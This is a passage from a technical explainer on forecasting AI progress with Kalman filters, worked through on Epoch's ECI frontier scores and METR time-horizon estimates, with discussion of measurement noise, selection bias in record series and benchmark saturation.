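When the score arrives, the forecast error is $e = y - \ell^-$. The update follows from a standard fact about Gaussian quantities: learning $y$ shifts the best estimate of any related quantity $x$ by $\text{Cov}(x,y)/\text{Var}(y)$ times the surprise in $y$. The covariance of the score with the level is $V_\ell^-$ and with the slope is $C^-$, since the measurement noise is independent of both. Dividing by $S$ gives the two gains:

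$$K_\ell = \frac{V_\ell^-}{S}, \qquad K_b = \frac{C^-}{S}$$

The new estimates and their variances are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\ell &= \ell^- + K_\ell\, e, \qquad \hat b = b^- + K_b\, e \\
V_\ell &= (1-K_\ell)V_\ell^-, \qquad C = (1-K_\ell)C^-, \qquad V_b = V_b^- - K_b C^-
\end{aligned}$$

A level gain of 0.8 means that the estimated level moves 80% of the way from the forecast to the new score. The update also changes the estimated slope, which nobody measures directly, because a score above the forecast is evidence that the trend has been rising faster than expected. To forecast beyond the next result, the forecaster repeats the prediction step without an update, and the variance grows each time.

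### Irregular release dates

Companies don't release models at regular intervals, and the time gap $\Delta$ enters the filter in two places. A longer gap carries the level further along the slope, and it gives the trend more time to change. *SpecKCast*, a paper about speeding up image generators, uses a version of the model suited to this. In *SpecKCast* (2026) random shocks perturb the slope continuously and the level accumulates the slope, so that both the transition and the process noise depend only on the time elapsed. Adding up the shocks over a gap of length $\Delta$ gives

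$$Q_b = q\,\Delta, \qquad Q_{\ell b} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, q\,\Delta^2, \qquad Q_\ell = \tfrac{1}{3}\, q\,\Delta^3$$

where $q$ is the rate at which the slope's variance grows. Doubling the gap doubles the slope's process noise and multiplies the level's by eight. Two models released in the same week have a $\Delta$ near zero, so the second score tells the forecaster a good deal about the level but almost nothing about whether the slope has changed since the first.

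An ordinary regression can handle irregular dates too, because each date enters as a value of $t$. A filter also uses the elapsed time to set how much weight old results get. After six months without a result, a filter with process noise gives a more uncertain estimate of the slope, while the uncertainty of a regression's estimate is unchanged.

### Why updating and refitting give the same answer

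If the line's constants are fixed, correcting a forecast after every result makes it no more responsive than refitting the line to all the data. With the same prior and the same data, the two procedures give exactly the same estimate and uncertainty.

Let $\theta = (a, b)$ be the constants of the line and $\phi_i = (1, t_i)$, so that $y_i = \phi_i^\top\theta + \varepsilon_i$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of every result:

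$$p(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)$$

A refit multiplies the prior by the likelihood factors for all the results at once. A recursive method multiplies the prior by the factor for one result, uses the product as its new prior, and repeats this when the next result arrives. The product is the same either way, so both methods give the same posterior for any likelihood in which the results are independent given $\theta$.

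In the Gaussian case the proof also shows where the filter's formulas come from. With prior mean $\theta_0$ and covariance $P_0$, fitting all $n$ results together gives

$$P_n^{-1} = P_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad \theta_n = P_n\Big(P_0^{-1}\theta_0 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i y_i\Big)$$

Result $n$ therefore adds a single term, $\phi_n\phi_n^\top/R$, to the inverse covariance. An algebraic rule called the Sherman–Morrison identity gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind. Applying it produces

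$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + \frac{P_{n-1}\phi_n}{R + \phi_n^\top P_{n-1}\phi_n}\,\big(y_n - \phi_n^\top\theta_{n-1}\big)$$

The last bracket is the forecast error, the denominator is its variance $S$, and the fraction is the gain. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026), a paper about how language models learn from their prompts, gives this proof in a few lines. Duran-Martin also checks the result on simulated data with two unknown constants, and the final running estimates match those from one regression on the whole dataset. Control engineers call the case of fixed constants recursive least squares, which *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives as a Kalman predictor for a constant set of parameters.

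So computing estimates recursively and letting the trend change are separate choices. *KFAS* (2016), which describes a statistics package, gives an example of a model with a drifting level and a constant slope. The filter still revises its estimate of the slope after every observation, and the last estimate, 0.84 with a standard error of 0.34, uses all the data.

A forecaster could also fit a moving trend without recursion, by treating every level and slope so far as an unknown and solving for all of them together after each result. This would give the same estimate of the present level and slope as the filter. The filter needs less computation because it carries forward five numbers instead of the full history, but the saving is negligible for a few dozen benchmark results.

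If a filter forecasts better than a refit from the same date, the improvement must come from a difference in the model. The filter may include process noise, discount old results in some other way, or account for measurement noise better, such as by using a larger $R$ for AI models with few benchmark scores. A regression can use those same measurement-noise weights. The prior can also differ, which is easy to overlook because ordinary regression has no visible prior. A gain over a frozen fit, by contrast, may come from newer data alone.

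### Discounting old results

Process noise has a close relative called forgetting. Before each update, the forecaster multiplies the old information by a factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

$$P_n^{-1} = \lambda\, P_{n-1}^{-1} + \frac{1}{R}\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, a result from ten updates ago has about 35% of the weight of a new one, and the total weight of all past results never exceeds ten times that of a new one. Multiplying the inverse covariance by $\lambda$ divides the covariance by $\lambda$, so forgetting amounts to adding process noise in proportion to the current uncertainty. *Adaptive Control* points out that several such rules correspond to particular Kalman predictors, and *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (2024), judging by its title, starts from forgetting rules and derives Kalman filters from them.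 Refitting on a recent window discards old results more abruptly, giving each one full weight until it leaves the window and none afterwards.

A forgetting factor fades all old information at a single rate, whereas the forecaster can set process noise separately for the level and the slope. The forecaster can then allow the level to jump while staying confident about the slope.

### An example with the ECI frontier

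Five record scores on the ECI happen to fall roughly half a year apart, which makes them convenient for working through the arithmetic. They come from the dataset that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130.00
- o1, December 2024: 142.67
- o3-pro, June 2025: 147.51
- GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025: 155.07
- Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.48

The gaps range from 175 to 184 days, so one step is half a year and $\Delta = 1$. The starting level of 130 has no uncertainty because Epoch defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The starting slope is the pace between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.5 points per step, and its variance is 1. The measurement variance is 2.25, a standard deviation of 1.5. This round number is reasonable because Epoch's 90% intervals for the four later scores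 correspond to standard deviations between about 0.9 and 2.

In June 2024 the forecast for December is 131.5, with variance $S = 1 + 2.25 = 3.25$. The actual score is 142.67, an error of 11.2. The gains for the level and the slope are both $1/3.25$, or 0.31, so the estimated slope rises from 1.5 to $1.5 + 0.31 \times 11.2$, or about 4.9 points per step. The estimated level becomes 134.9, still far below the score. The forecast for June 2025 is therefore 139.9, and the error is 7.6.

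Two filters start this way. In the first, the slope is constant, so every later result refines the same slope estimate. In the second, the forecaster adds 4 to the slope's variance after each move, which allows the slope to change by about two points per step. Neither filter adds process noise directly to the level. The table compares their errors with those of a line frozen in June 2024. Errors are positive where the score was above the forecast.

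| Result | Line frozen in June 2024 | Constant-slope filter, next step | Moving-slope filter, next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| June 2025 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| December 2025 | 20.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| June 2026 | 26.5 | 1.4 | −2.1 |

The frozen line looks hopeless, but it is forecasting up to two years ahead while the filters forecast six months ahead with fresh data. Most of the improvement doesn't require a moving slope. The constant-slope filter is, by the proof above, the same thing as refitting one line after each result, and it cuts the error for June 2026 from 26.5 to 1.4. Anyone can check this by computing its June 2025 slope in a single batch, from the two scores then available:

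$$\hat b = \frac{1.5 + (1 \times 12.67 + 2 \times 17.51)/2.25}{1 + (1^2+2^2)/2.25} = 7.04$$

The recursive route, from 1.5 to 4.94 to 7.04, ends in the same place.

The two filters start to differ at the June 2025 result, because the extra variance in the slope takes one more step to reach the level. There, the same error of 7.6 raises the slope to 7.0 in the constant-slope filter, where the slope gain is 0.28, and to 9.5 in the moving-slope filter, where it is 0.60. The constant-slope filter's slope gain then keeps falling, to 0.18 and 0.12, as evidence accumulates. In the moving-slope filter, the slope gain settles at about 0.56 and the level gain settles at about 0.82, so each new score almost replaces the old estimate of the level.

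After the first result, the slope's variance is 0.69. Adding 4 raises it to 4.69, which discards about 85% of the accumulated information about the slope. This helps when the pace has just changed, as it had here with the arrival of reasoning models, but it would discard useful information if the pace had been steady and the scores merely noisy.

### The price of flexibility

Starting from June 2025, the two filters give these forecasts for June 2026:

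| Method | Forecast | 90% half-width | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-slope filter | 158.2 | 4.4 | 153.8 to 162.6 |
| Moving-slope filter | 164.6 | 9.8 | 154.8 to 174.4 |

The score was 162.48, which is inside both intervals but only about 0.1 below the top of the narrower one. The moving-slope forecast missed by 2.1 instead of 4.3, but its interval was more than twice as wide. On this one outcome, it still had the better log score (2.76 against 3.19) and the better CRPS (1.7 against 2.9), so the smaller error outweighed the extra width. If the score had been 158, the narrower forecast would have scored better on both measures.

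A line fitted in June 2025 with the same prior and then frozen would give exactly the same forecast of 158.2. The line frozen a year earlier gives 136. Delaying the one-off fit by a year removes 22 points of error, while the choice between a constant and a moving slope in June 2025 shifts the forecast by about 6. How accurate fitting once looks depends heavily on when the forecaster fits the line, and fitting it shortly before a change in pace will make the method look terrible.

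The prior matters about as much as the slope model. An ordinary least-squares line through the three scores known in June 2025, with no prior, gives 166.3 for June 2026, which is higher than the moving-slope forecast even though the line assumes a constant slope. The constant-slope filter gave a lower forecast because its prior held the slope fairly close to 1.5 points per step. Someone who compared a default regression with a default Kalman filter on these data could easily mistake the effect of different priors for an effect of updating.

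A later result gives a small test on data outside the example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, five months after Claude Fable 5, so $\Delta$ is about 0.84. Starting from June 2026, the constant-slope filter gives 168.4, with a 90% interval from 165.2 to 171.7. The moving-slope filter gives 169.8, with an interval from 164.6 to 175.1. Of these two intervals, only the moving-slope filter's contains the score. Epoch's line, which it fitted once to the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June, gives about 167.9 for that date, with a 90% interval from roughly 164.4 to 173.9, so the score was at the interval's upper edge. Epoch had changed its estimation method by November, but Bogaart and colleagues estimated the typical effect at about one point.

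Both filters also give a steeper slope than Epoch's line, which rises by 14 points a year, or 7 per step. In June 2026 the constant-slope estimate is 7.9 points per step and the moving-slope estimate is 8.3. The frontier had jumped by 12.7 points in the second half of 2024, then rose by between 4.8 and 7.6 in each half-year after that. A weakness of both filters is that they can't model the jump as a one-off rise in the level, because $Q_\ell$ is zero, so all of it goes into the slope. A forecaster who expected occasional jumps would give the level some process noise, and would probably get a lower slope.

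None of this shows which method is better. The variances are illustrative, four forecasts are far too few, and anyone choosing a slope variance in late 2026 already knows that the slope changed. The scores are also current estimates, not the ones a forecaster would have seen at the time. For instance, Claude Fable 5 scored 161 when ProPakistani covered its record in June 2026, but 162.48 in the September data.

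### Where the process noise comes from

The usual way to choose the variances is maximum likelihood. For any candidate values, the filter produces a forecast and a variance for each result, and the log-likelihood adds up how probable the actual results were:

$$\log L = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ln 2\pi S_i + \frac{e_i^2}{S_i}\right)$$

A larger process noise makes every $S_i$ larger, which increases the penalty from the first term and reduces the penalty from the second. The best value balances the two. *StateSpaceModels.jl* (2019), which describes another software package, explains that the program has to run the whole filter again for each candidate value. The program starts its search from random values.

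Apart from its sign, this is the sum of the log scores of the next-result forecasts. Maximum likelihood therefore tunes the filter for predicting the next result, which may not be the target the forecaster cares about. In the ECI example, with the other settings unchanged, the likelihood is highest at a slope variance of about 17, mainly because a large value makes the error of 7.6 in June 2025 less surprising. Starting from June 2025, a filter with that variance forecasts 169.4 for June 2026, with a 90% half-width of 17, which is nearly 7 points too high.

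The likelihood is also almost flat, so any slope variance between roughly 1 and 200 passes the conventional 95% cut-off. The slope changes slowly at the low end of that range and could double or fall to zero within six months at the high end. There are enough results to reject a constant slope, but too few to determine how fast the slope changes.

Measurement noise is easier to separate from process noise if it is estimated independently, because the same scatter can otherwise count as either. *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz--Thompson Estimation* (2026), which tracks how common an infection is, estimates the measurement variance by resampling the survey data, and gives the level and slope separate process variances. Forecasters can do something similar with the ECI, whose September intervals come from 500 resampled versions of the benchmark data. But $R$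 should also include scatter that those intervals don't cover, because a company may release a model that is unusually strong or weak for its date, and that model would be off the trend even if the benchmarks measured it perfectly.

For the slope variance, a forecaster with a short record needs a prior. One rough basis is the size of past changes. Epoch AI finds a slope of 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for reasoning models, a change of 4 points per half-year step. One such change in the six and a half steps since GPT-4 gives an average squared change of about 2.5 per step, so the value of 4 in the example is somewhat generous. The estimate rests on a single event, and a forecaster in 2024 didn't have it. A better procedure is to put a probability distribution on the slope variance and average the forecasts over it:

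$$p(y^* \mid \text{data}) = \int p(y^* \mid Q_b, \text{data})\; p(Q_b \mid \text{data})\; dQ_b$$

The resulting forecast has heavier tails than any single Gaussian because it gives some weight to values of $Q_b$ that allow large changes in the trend.

Duran-Martin ran a Kalman filter on a simulated regression in which the true coefficients occasionally jumped to new random values, and varied only the process noise. With almost no process noise, the filter kept its old estimates after a jump, while with too much it quickly discarded useful information and risked overreacting to noise in the data. He concludes that an ideal method would adjust the process noise as it ran.

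### How a wrong filter becomes overconfident

The update formulas for $V_\ell$, $V_b$ and $C$ use the release dates and the assumed variances, but not the scores. A Kalman filter's stated uncertainty therefore doesn't depend on how accurate its forecasts have been. In the ECI example, the first error was 6.2 times the forecast's standard deviation, which should almost never happen if the model is right. The slope's variance still fell from 1 to 0.69, just as it would have if the score had matched the forecast of 131.5.

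This is correct when the model is true, because a surprising score then reflects only unusually large noise, and each measurement reduces uncertainty by an amount the forecaster can calculate beforehand. It fails when the model is false, because with no process noise the variance of a constant slope shrinks towards zero as results accumulate, even if no constant slope fits them. In the example, the slope's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.26 in two years. Three of the four next-step results fell outside the constant-slope filter's 90% intervals, and two fell outside the moving-slope filter's.

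*Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates, 2026) illustrates the problem with a quantity that stays constant for 20 observations and then changes abruptly. The paper's filter has a measurement variance of 1 and a process variance of only 0.0001. If it began with a vague prior, by the time of the change it would move only about a twentieth of the way towards each new observation. Its estimate would stay wrong for many steps, with a narrow interval around it.

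The simplest protection is to compare the errors with the variances the filter predicted. If the noise settings are right, the squared error divided by its predicted variance, $e^2/S$, averages about 1. In the example it averages 13 for the constant-slope filter and 11 for the moving-slope filter, mostly because of the first error, which is large relative to its predicted variance because both filters start with too little uncertainty about the slope. *SpecKCast* uses this comparison to adjust the assumed noise as the filter runs. The check is slow with benchmark results because a handful of errors can average well above or below 1 by chance.

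Shen and colleagues propose changing the update itself. Ordinary Bayesian updating scores a distribution over states by how well each state, on its own, explains the new observation. Their version scores the forecast made by the whole distribution, so a spread of possible states can score well when no single state does. A surprising result then widens the stated uncertainty. In their example, the first observation after the change barely moves the estimate but increases its variance. The next observation then moves the estimate quickly. The method has no extra settings to choose, but it runs 10 to 20 times slower than the standard filter, which hardly matters for a forecaster with one new result a month.

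They compared it with several other filters on simulated tracking problems, running each 500 times. When the only problem was too many extreme measurement errors, a filter that gives less weight to surprising observations did best. When the object changed speed in ways the model didn't allow for, their method did better. In a separate simulation of the atmosphere, two of the filters that discount or reject outliers did worse than a standard one. After a real change, the new observations are far from the forecast, so a filter that rejects outliers ignores them. Its estimate then stays where it was, and the following observations look like outliers too.

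## How much should one noisy benchmark result move the forecast?

A filter corrects its forecast less when the measurement is noisier, and individual time horizons are much noisier than the ECI scores in the earlier example. Companies have released stronger models since Claude Opus 4.6, but METR's estimate of about 12 hours for that model is a useful example because METR has published an unusually detailed account of the errors in that estimate.

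### The update for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings. The 95% interval of a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the measurement noise has a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the gain is

$$K = \frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.93^2} \approx 0.22$$

A result one doubling above the forecast should therefore raise the estimated level by about 0.22 doublings. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was about one doubling above the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, so the trend pointed to a little over six hours. A forecaster who expected six hours should move to about seven. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, this change brings forecast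 dates forward by about a month, while adopting the 12-hour result outright would bring them forward by more than four months. The forecast's standard deviation falls only from 0.5 to 0.44 doublings.

Earlier results deserved more weight. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings and a gain of 0.49. Kwa was already unsure whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

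The interval for Opus 4.6 is also lopsided. It extends 2.5 doublings above 12 hours but only 1.2 below, which corresponds to standard deviations of about 1.25 and 0.6 doublings. A forecaster who expected six hours should use the smaller standard deviation, because it describes the uncertainty below 12 hours. The gain is then 0.41, and the estimate rises to eight hours. A forecaster who expected 24 hours should use the larger standard deviation, which gives a gain of 0.14 and an estimate of 22 hours. Both calculations are approximate because they treat METR's interval as a measure of how plausible each true horizon is, although the interval comes from resampling the tasks and runs.

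Cotra reacted much more strongly, raising her December forecast from a median of 24 hours to a guess of more than 100. Her January percentiles imply a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings for the December level. Even if errors in the February and December forecasts were perfectly correlated, a one-doubling surprise with this much noise would justify raising the December median only to about 31 hours, so the rest of the increase needs other support.

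Cotra gave two other reasons. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had completed well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Only the second reason is independent of the 12-hour estimate, because the 14 solved tasks are part of the data behind it. A forecaster who updates on both the estimate and the solved tasks counts the same successes twice.

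### Errors that more runs can and cannot reduce

The most familiar source of error is chance variation between runs. METR runs each model six times per task, and more runs would give a more precise success rate on that task. But a time horizon is about tasks of a given length in general, and repeated runs of one task say less about those. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, all successes or all failures, when independent runs would have produced about 60%. If the correlation between runs is $\rho$, then $n$ runs contain as much information as

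$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, six runs are worth 1.7 independent runs, and a thousand are worth just under two.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. The suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, but few of them are hard enough to test a strong model. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025.

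The post's author, shash42, argued in December 2025 that a developer could easily inflate its horizon, even unintentionally, because there were so few tasks and their topics were public. The informative tasks for Opus 4.6 are longer still. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that the model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes, so those tasks do little to locate its 50% point. More tasks would reduce this error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

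Human completion times are uncertain too. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but 29% of the tasks have no usable human time and rely on an expert's estimate. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of a task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

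Prompts, agent software and token budgets can bias a result, and repeating the test doesn't reveal the bias because every run of a model uses the same setup. A poor setup makes the model look weaker, while undetected cheating on the scoring makes it look stronger. METR chooses the software for each model on a separate set of tasks and has people review suspicious runs. It also tested the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and found no significant difference from its usual software. That is reassuring for METR's suite, but commenters on the "bigger boat" post said that scores on other benchmarks vary a good deal with the software.

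### What METR's modelling note changes

METR's published interval covers the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. It doesn't cover noise in the human times or the choice of success curve. The March note tested these separately, with the following results for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h | −0.2 |
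| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 h | −0.4 |
| Same curve steepness for every model | about 8 h 20 min | −0.5 |
| Correction for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −0.7 |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min | −1.2 |

The third row is odd because better performance on short tasks gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. It then falls more slowly on the right, where the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain it, and crosses 50% later. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% earlier.

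Using the same steepness for every model avoids some of this distortion. It also predicted held-out task families better than any other curve METR tried, apparently because estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than it removes.

The noise correction addresses errors in the tasks' listed times. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times are too high, so success on them makes a model look stronger than it is. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

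The private-task result depends on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 failed every time on one of these, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. The successes are probably real, but they show how much a few tasks can change the headline figure.

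Almost all of these changes lower the horizon, so a forecaster shouldn't treat them only as extra noise around 12 hours. With the noise-corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes, a forecast of six hours is only 0.35 doublings too low, and a gain of 0.22 raises it by 0.08 doublings. The published estimate, with its lopsided interval, supported an increase of 0.41 doublings. Reasonable treatments of the same result therefore bring forecast dates forward by between about ten days and just under two months, and none of them justifies restarting the trend at 12 hours.

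### Errors that models share

METR tests every model on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set of long tasks raises the horizons of all strong models together. Let $s$ be the shared error, with variance $R_s$, and $\varepsilon_j$ the error specific to model $j$, with variance $R_\varepsilon$:

$$y_j = \ell_j + s + \varepsilon_j$$

If $n$ models have the same true level, the average of their scores has an error variance of $R_s + R_\varepsilon/n$. Adding models reduces only the second term. A standard filter treats all the errors as independent, so it uses a variance of $(R_s+R_\varepsilon)/n$.

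Suppose each result has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings and four-fifths of the variance is shared across results. After ten results, the filter would calculate a standard deviation of 0.16 for the level instead of the correct 0.46. Its 90% intervals would contain the true level only about 43% of the time. To fix this, the forecaster can add the shared error to the filter as another unknown with its own variance.

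The shared error does little harm to a forecast of METR's next score on the same tasks, because most of it will affect that score too. It matters fully when forecasting capability itself or scores on a new set of tasks.

The difference between two models' scores is more precise than either score alone when the correlation between their errors is above one half. If that correlation is $r$ and each error has variance $R$, the difference has variance $2R(1-r)$. In the example above, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings, compared with 0.51 for either score.

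When two models share errors, the difference between them can be clear even if their intervals overlap. This weakens one criticism in the "bigger boat" post, that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously better. A METR employee replied that differences between models are generally significant because the errors are shared. Kwa was more cautious in the January note, describing the errors in comparisons as only "a bit smaller". The published intervals can't show how strongly the errors are correlated, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model. Drawing one set of tasks at a time and refitting every model to it would show the correlation.

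### Which errors distort the trend

If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. It accounted for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times, and carried the uncertainty through to the trend. Accounting for failed attempts alone raised horizons by 28–47%, but doubling times in the reanalysis changed by less than 10%.

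The reanalysis also found that uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. If that figure applies to Opus 4.6, the noise rises from 0.93 to 1.06 doublings and the gain falls from 0.22 to 0.18. Korenblit fitted another model that allowed for errors in the human times and found that assuming much noisier guesses changed little.

An error that grows with task length does affect the slope. Suppose METR's task times are accurate for the shortest tasks and twice too long for the longest. If the error builds up evenly over a 10,000-fold range of lengths (13.3 doublings), growth looks only about 8% faster than it is. If the whole error builds up between one-hour and eight-hour tasks, three real doublings look like four, and growth over that range looks a third faster.

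The long-run trend is therefore safer than the recent one, which a filter with a moving slope relies on most. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, so their lengths are estimated. Kwa reports that a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, is concerned that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test for a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster, long tasks would look too short and recent growth too slow.

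Even accurate human times wouldn't fully capture how difficult tasks are for an AI. The clearest example is the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that average difficulty barely rises with human time. Using results from 26 AIs, they gave each task its own difficulty and let average difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, whereas METR assumes a straight line in the logarithm of time. On their curve, difficulty increases much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases in time.

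If $f$ is the curve from the logarithm of human time to difficulty, and a model's ability $A$ is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, then

$$\frac{d \log h}{dt} = \frac{1}{f'(\log h)}\,\frac{dA}{dt}$$

Where the curve is a third as steep as usual, the same rate of improvement makes the horizon grow three times as fast. A filter that treats errors as independent noise can't remove this burst of growth, because neighbouring models on the flatter stretch all have the same distortion.

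METR's straight-line method seems to have distorted its published series only slightly. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, and some of their horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. But the largest changes were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the three versions nearly coincided for the strongest models. On METR's scale, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability matched METR's values almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996), so the straight-line method had in effect been tracking ability. A forecaster can track ability with a filter and convert it into hours only at the end, though nobody yet knows the shape of the curve for much longer tasks.

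### The bias from taking the best score

A frontier series also tends to overstate capability, even if every individual score is unbiased, because the highest score is likely to include a positive error. If five equally able models have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 ECI points, the best of the five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

A constant bias of this kind raises the trend without changing its slope, but the slope changes if the number of closely matched models changes. With two equally able models, the top score is expected to exceed their true ability by 0.85 points, and with ten models by 2.3 points. If the field grew from two to ten over two years, the frontier would appear to rise by 0.7 points a year without any model improving. That is 5% of the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for reasoning models, but 12% of the earlier pace of 6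 points. Growing measurement noise also makes the frontier appear to rise, which matters more for time horizons, whose errors have increased as models approach the limits of the task suite.

This bias is smaller when the models share some of their error, because shared error raises or lowers all their scores together and doesn't change which one ranks first. If half of the error variance is shared, the excess for five models falls from 1.7 points to 1.2. Real differences in ability also reduce the bias. Lee's leading ECI scores of 166, 164 and 162 are far enough apart that the order is probably right. With independent errors of 1.5 points and no other information, the chance that GPT-6 Astra is really ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 is about 83%.

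A lucky record also stands until a later model beats it. Suppose one model scores two points above its true ability, and the next model is one point better but gets an accurate score. The second model doesn't set a record, so the frontier series leaves it out. A filter updated only on records therefore uses the lucky score without the later result that suggests it was too high.

A forecaster can avoid much of this by modelling all releases. One simple version assumes that the true abilities of models released at about the same time vary around a common trend $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$. The estimate for each model is then

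$$\hat c_j = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y_j-\mu)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. If the models are equally able, $\tau$ is zero and every estimate falls back to the common trend, which removes the bias. For Lee's three scores, ignoring differences in release date, the average is 164 and the variance is 4. Measurement noise accounts for 2.25 of that variance, so a score should keep about 44% of its distance from the average. Astra's estimate falls from 166 to 164.9. Three scores are too few to estimate $\tau$ well, and these three are already the top of a larger field, so the correction should probably be bigger.

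Using all releases also preserves information that a frontier series discards. If several major models in a row fail to set a record, progress may have slowed, but the frontier series shows only a gap between dates. To use all releases, the forecaster must also assume how far ordinary ones fall below the frontier. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a single bell curve around the trend would fit badly, and a change in the mix of small and large models could look like a change in progress. The forecaster can give small models their own trend or leave them out, as long as the rule doesn't depend on their scores. METR's choice of models is harder to correct for, because METR gives priority to models that matter for its risk assessments.

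## What happens when the benchmark changes or reaches its ceiling?

Every method described so far assumes that next year's scores will be on the same scale as this year's, but frontier benchmarks now seldom last that long. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (reported that month by the technology site QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which frontier models had scored under 1% in March. The 97.6% is for a revised version of Tier 4, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 5% at launch.

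### Why a saturated score can't be extended

A straight line through the two FrontierMath scores rises by 6.6 points a month and passes 100% eleven days after the second score. A logistic curve through the same scores stays below 100% and forecasts 99.99% a year later. That forecast may well be correct, but it would be correct whether the model was slightly better or vastly better.

Updating with each result doesn't help when a benchmark nears its ceiling. If the next scores are 98% and 99%, a filter that tracks the percentage will lower its slope estimate towards zero, and the estimated uncertainty in the slope may shrink, even if models are improving as fast as ever.

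Converting the score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes the ceiling but makes high scores very sensitive to single tasks. On a test with 50 tasks, going from 25 correct to 26 raises the log-odds by 0.08. Going from 48 to 49 raises them by 0.71, and 50 out of 50 gives infinity. One lucky guess or faulty task near the top therefore counts about nine times as much as one in the middle. The forecaster needs harder tasks and a way to relate scores on them to the old scores.

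### Linking two versions

Linking puts scores from two versions of a test on one scale. It requires something that the versions share, either models that took both or tasks that appear in both. The usual tool is the two-parameter item-response model, which gives the probability that model $j$ solves task $i$:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - d_i)\big)$$

This is the ECI's formula applied to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Here $\theta_j$ is ability, $d_i$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_i$ is its steepness, or discrimination. Nguyen and Fithian use a simpler version for METR's tasks that gives every task the same discrimination.

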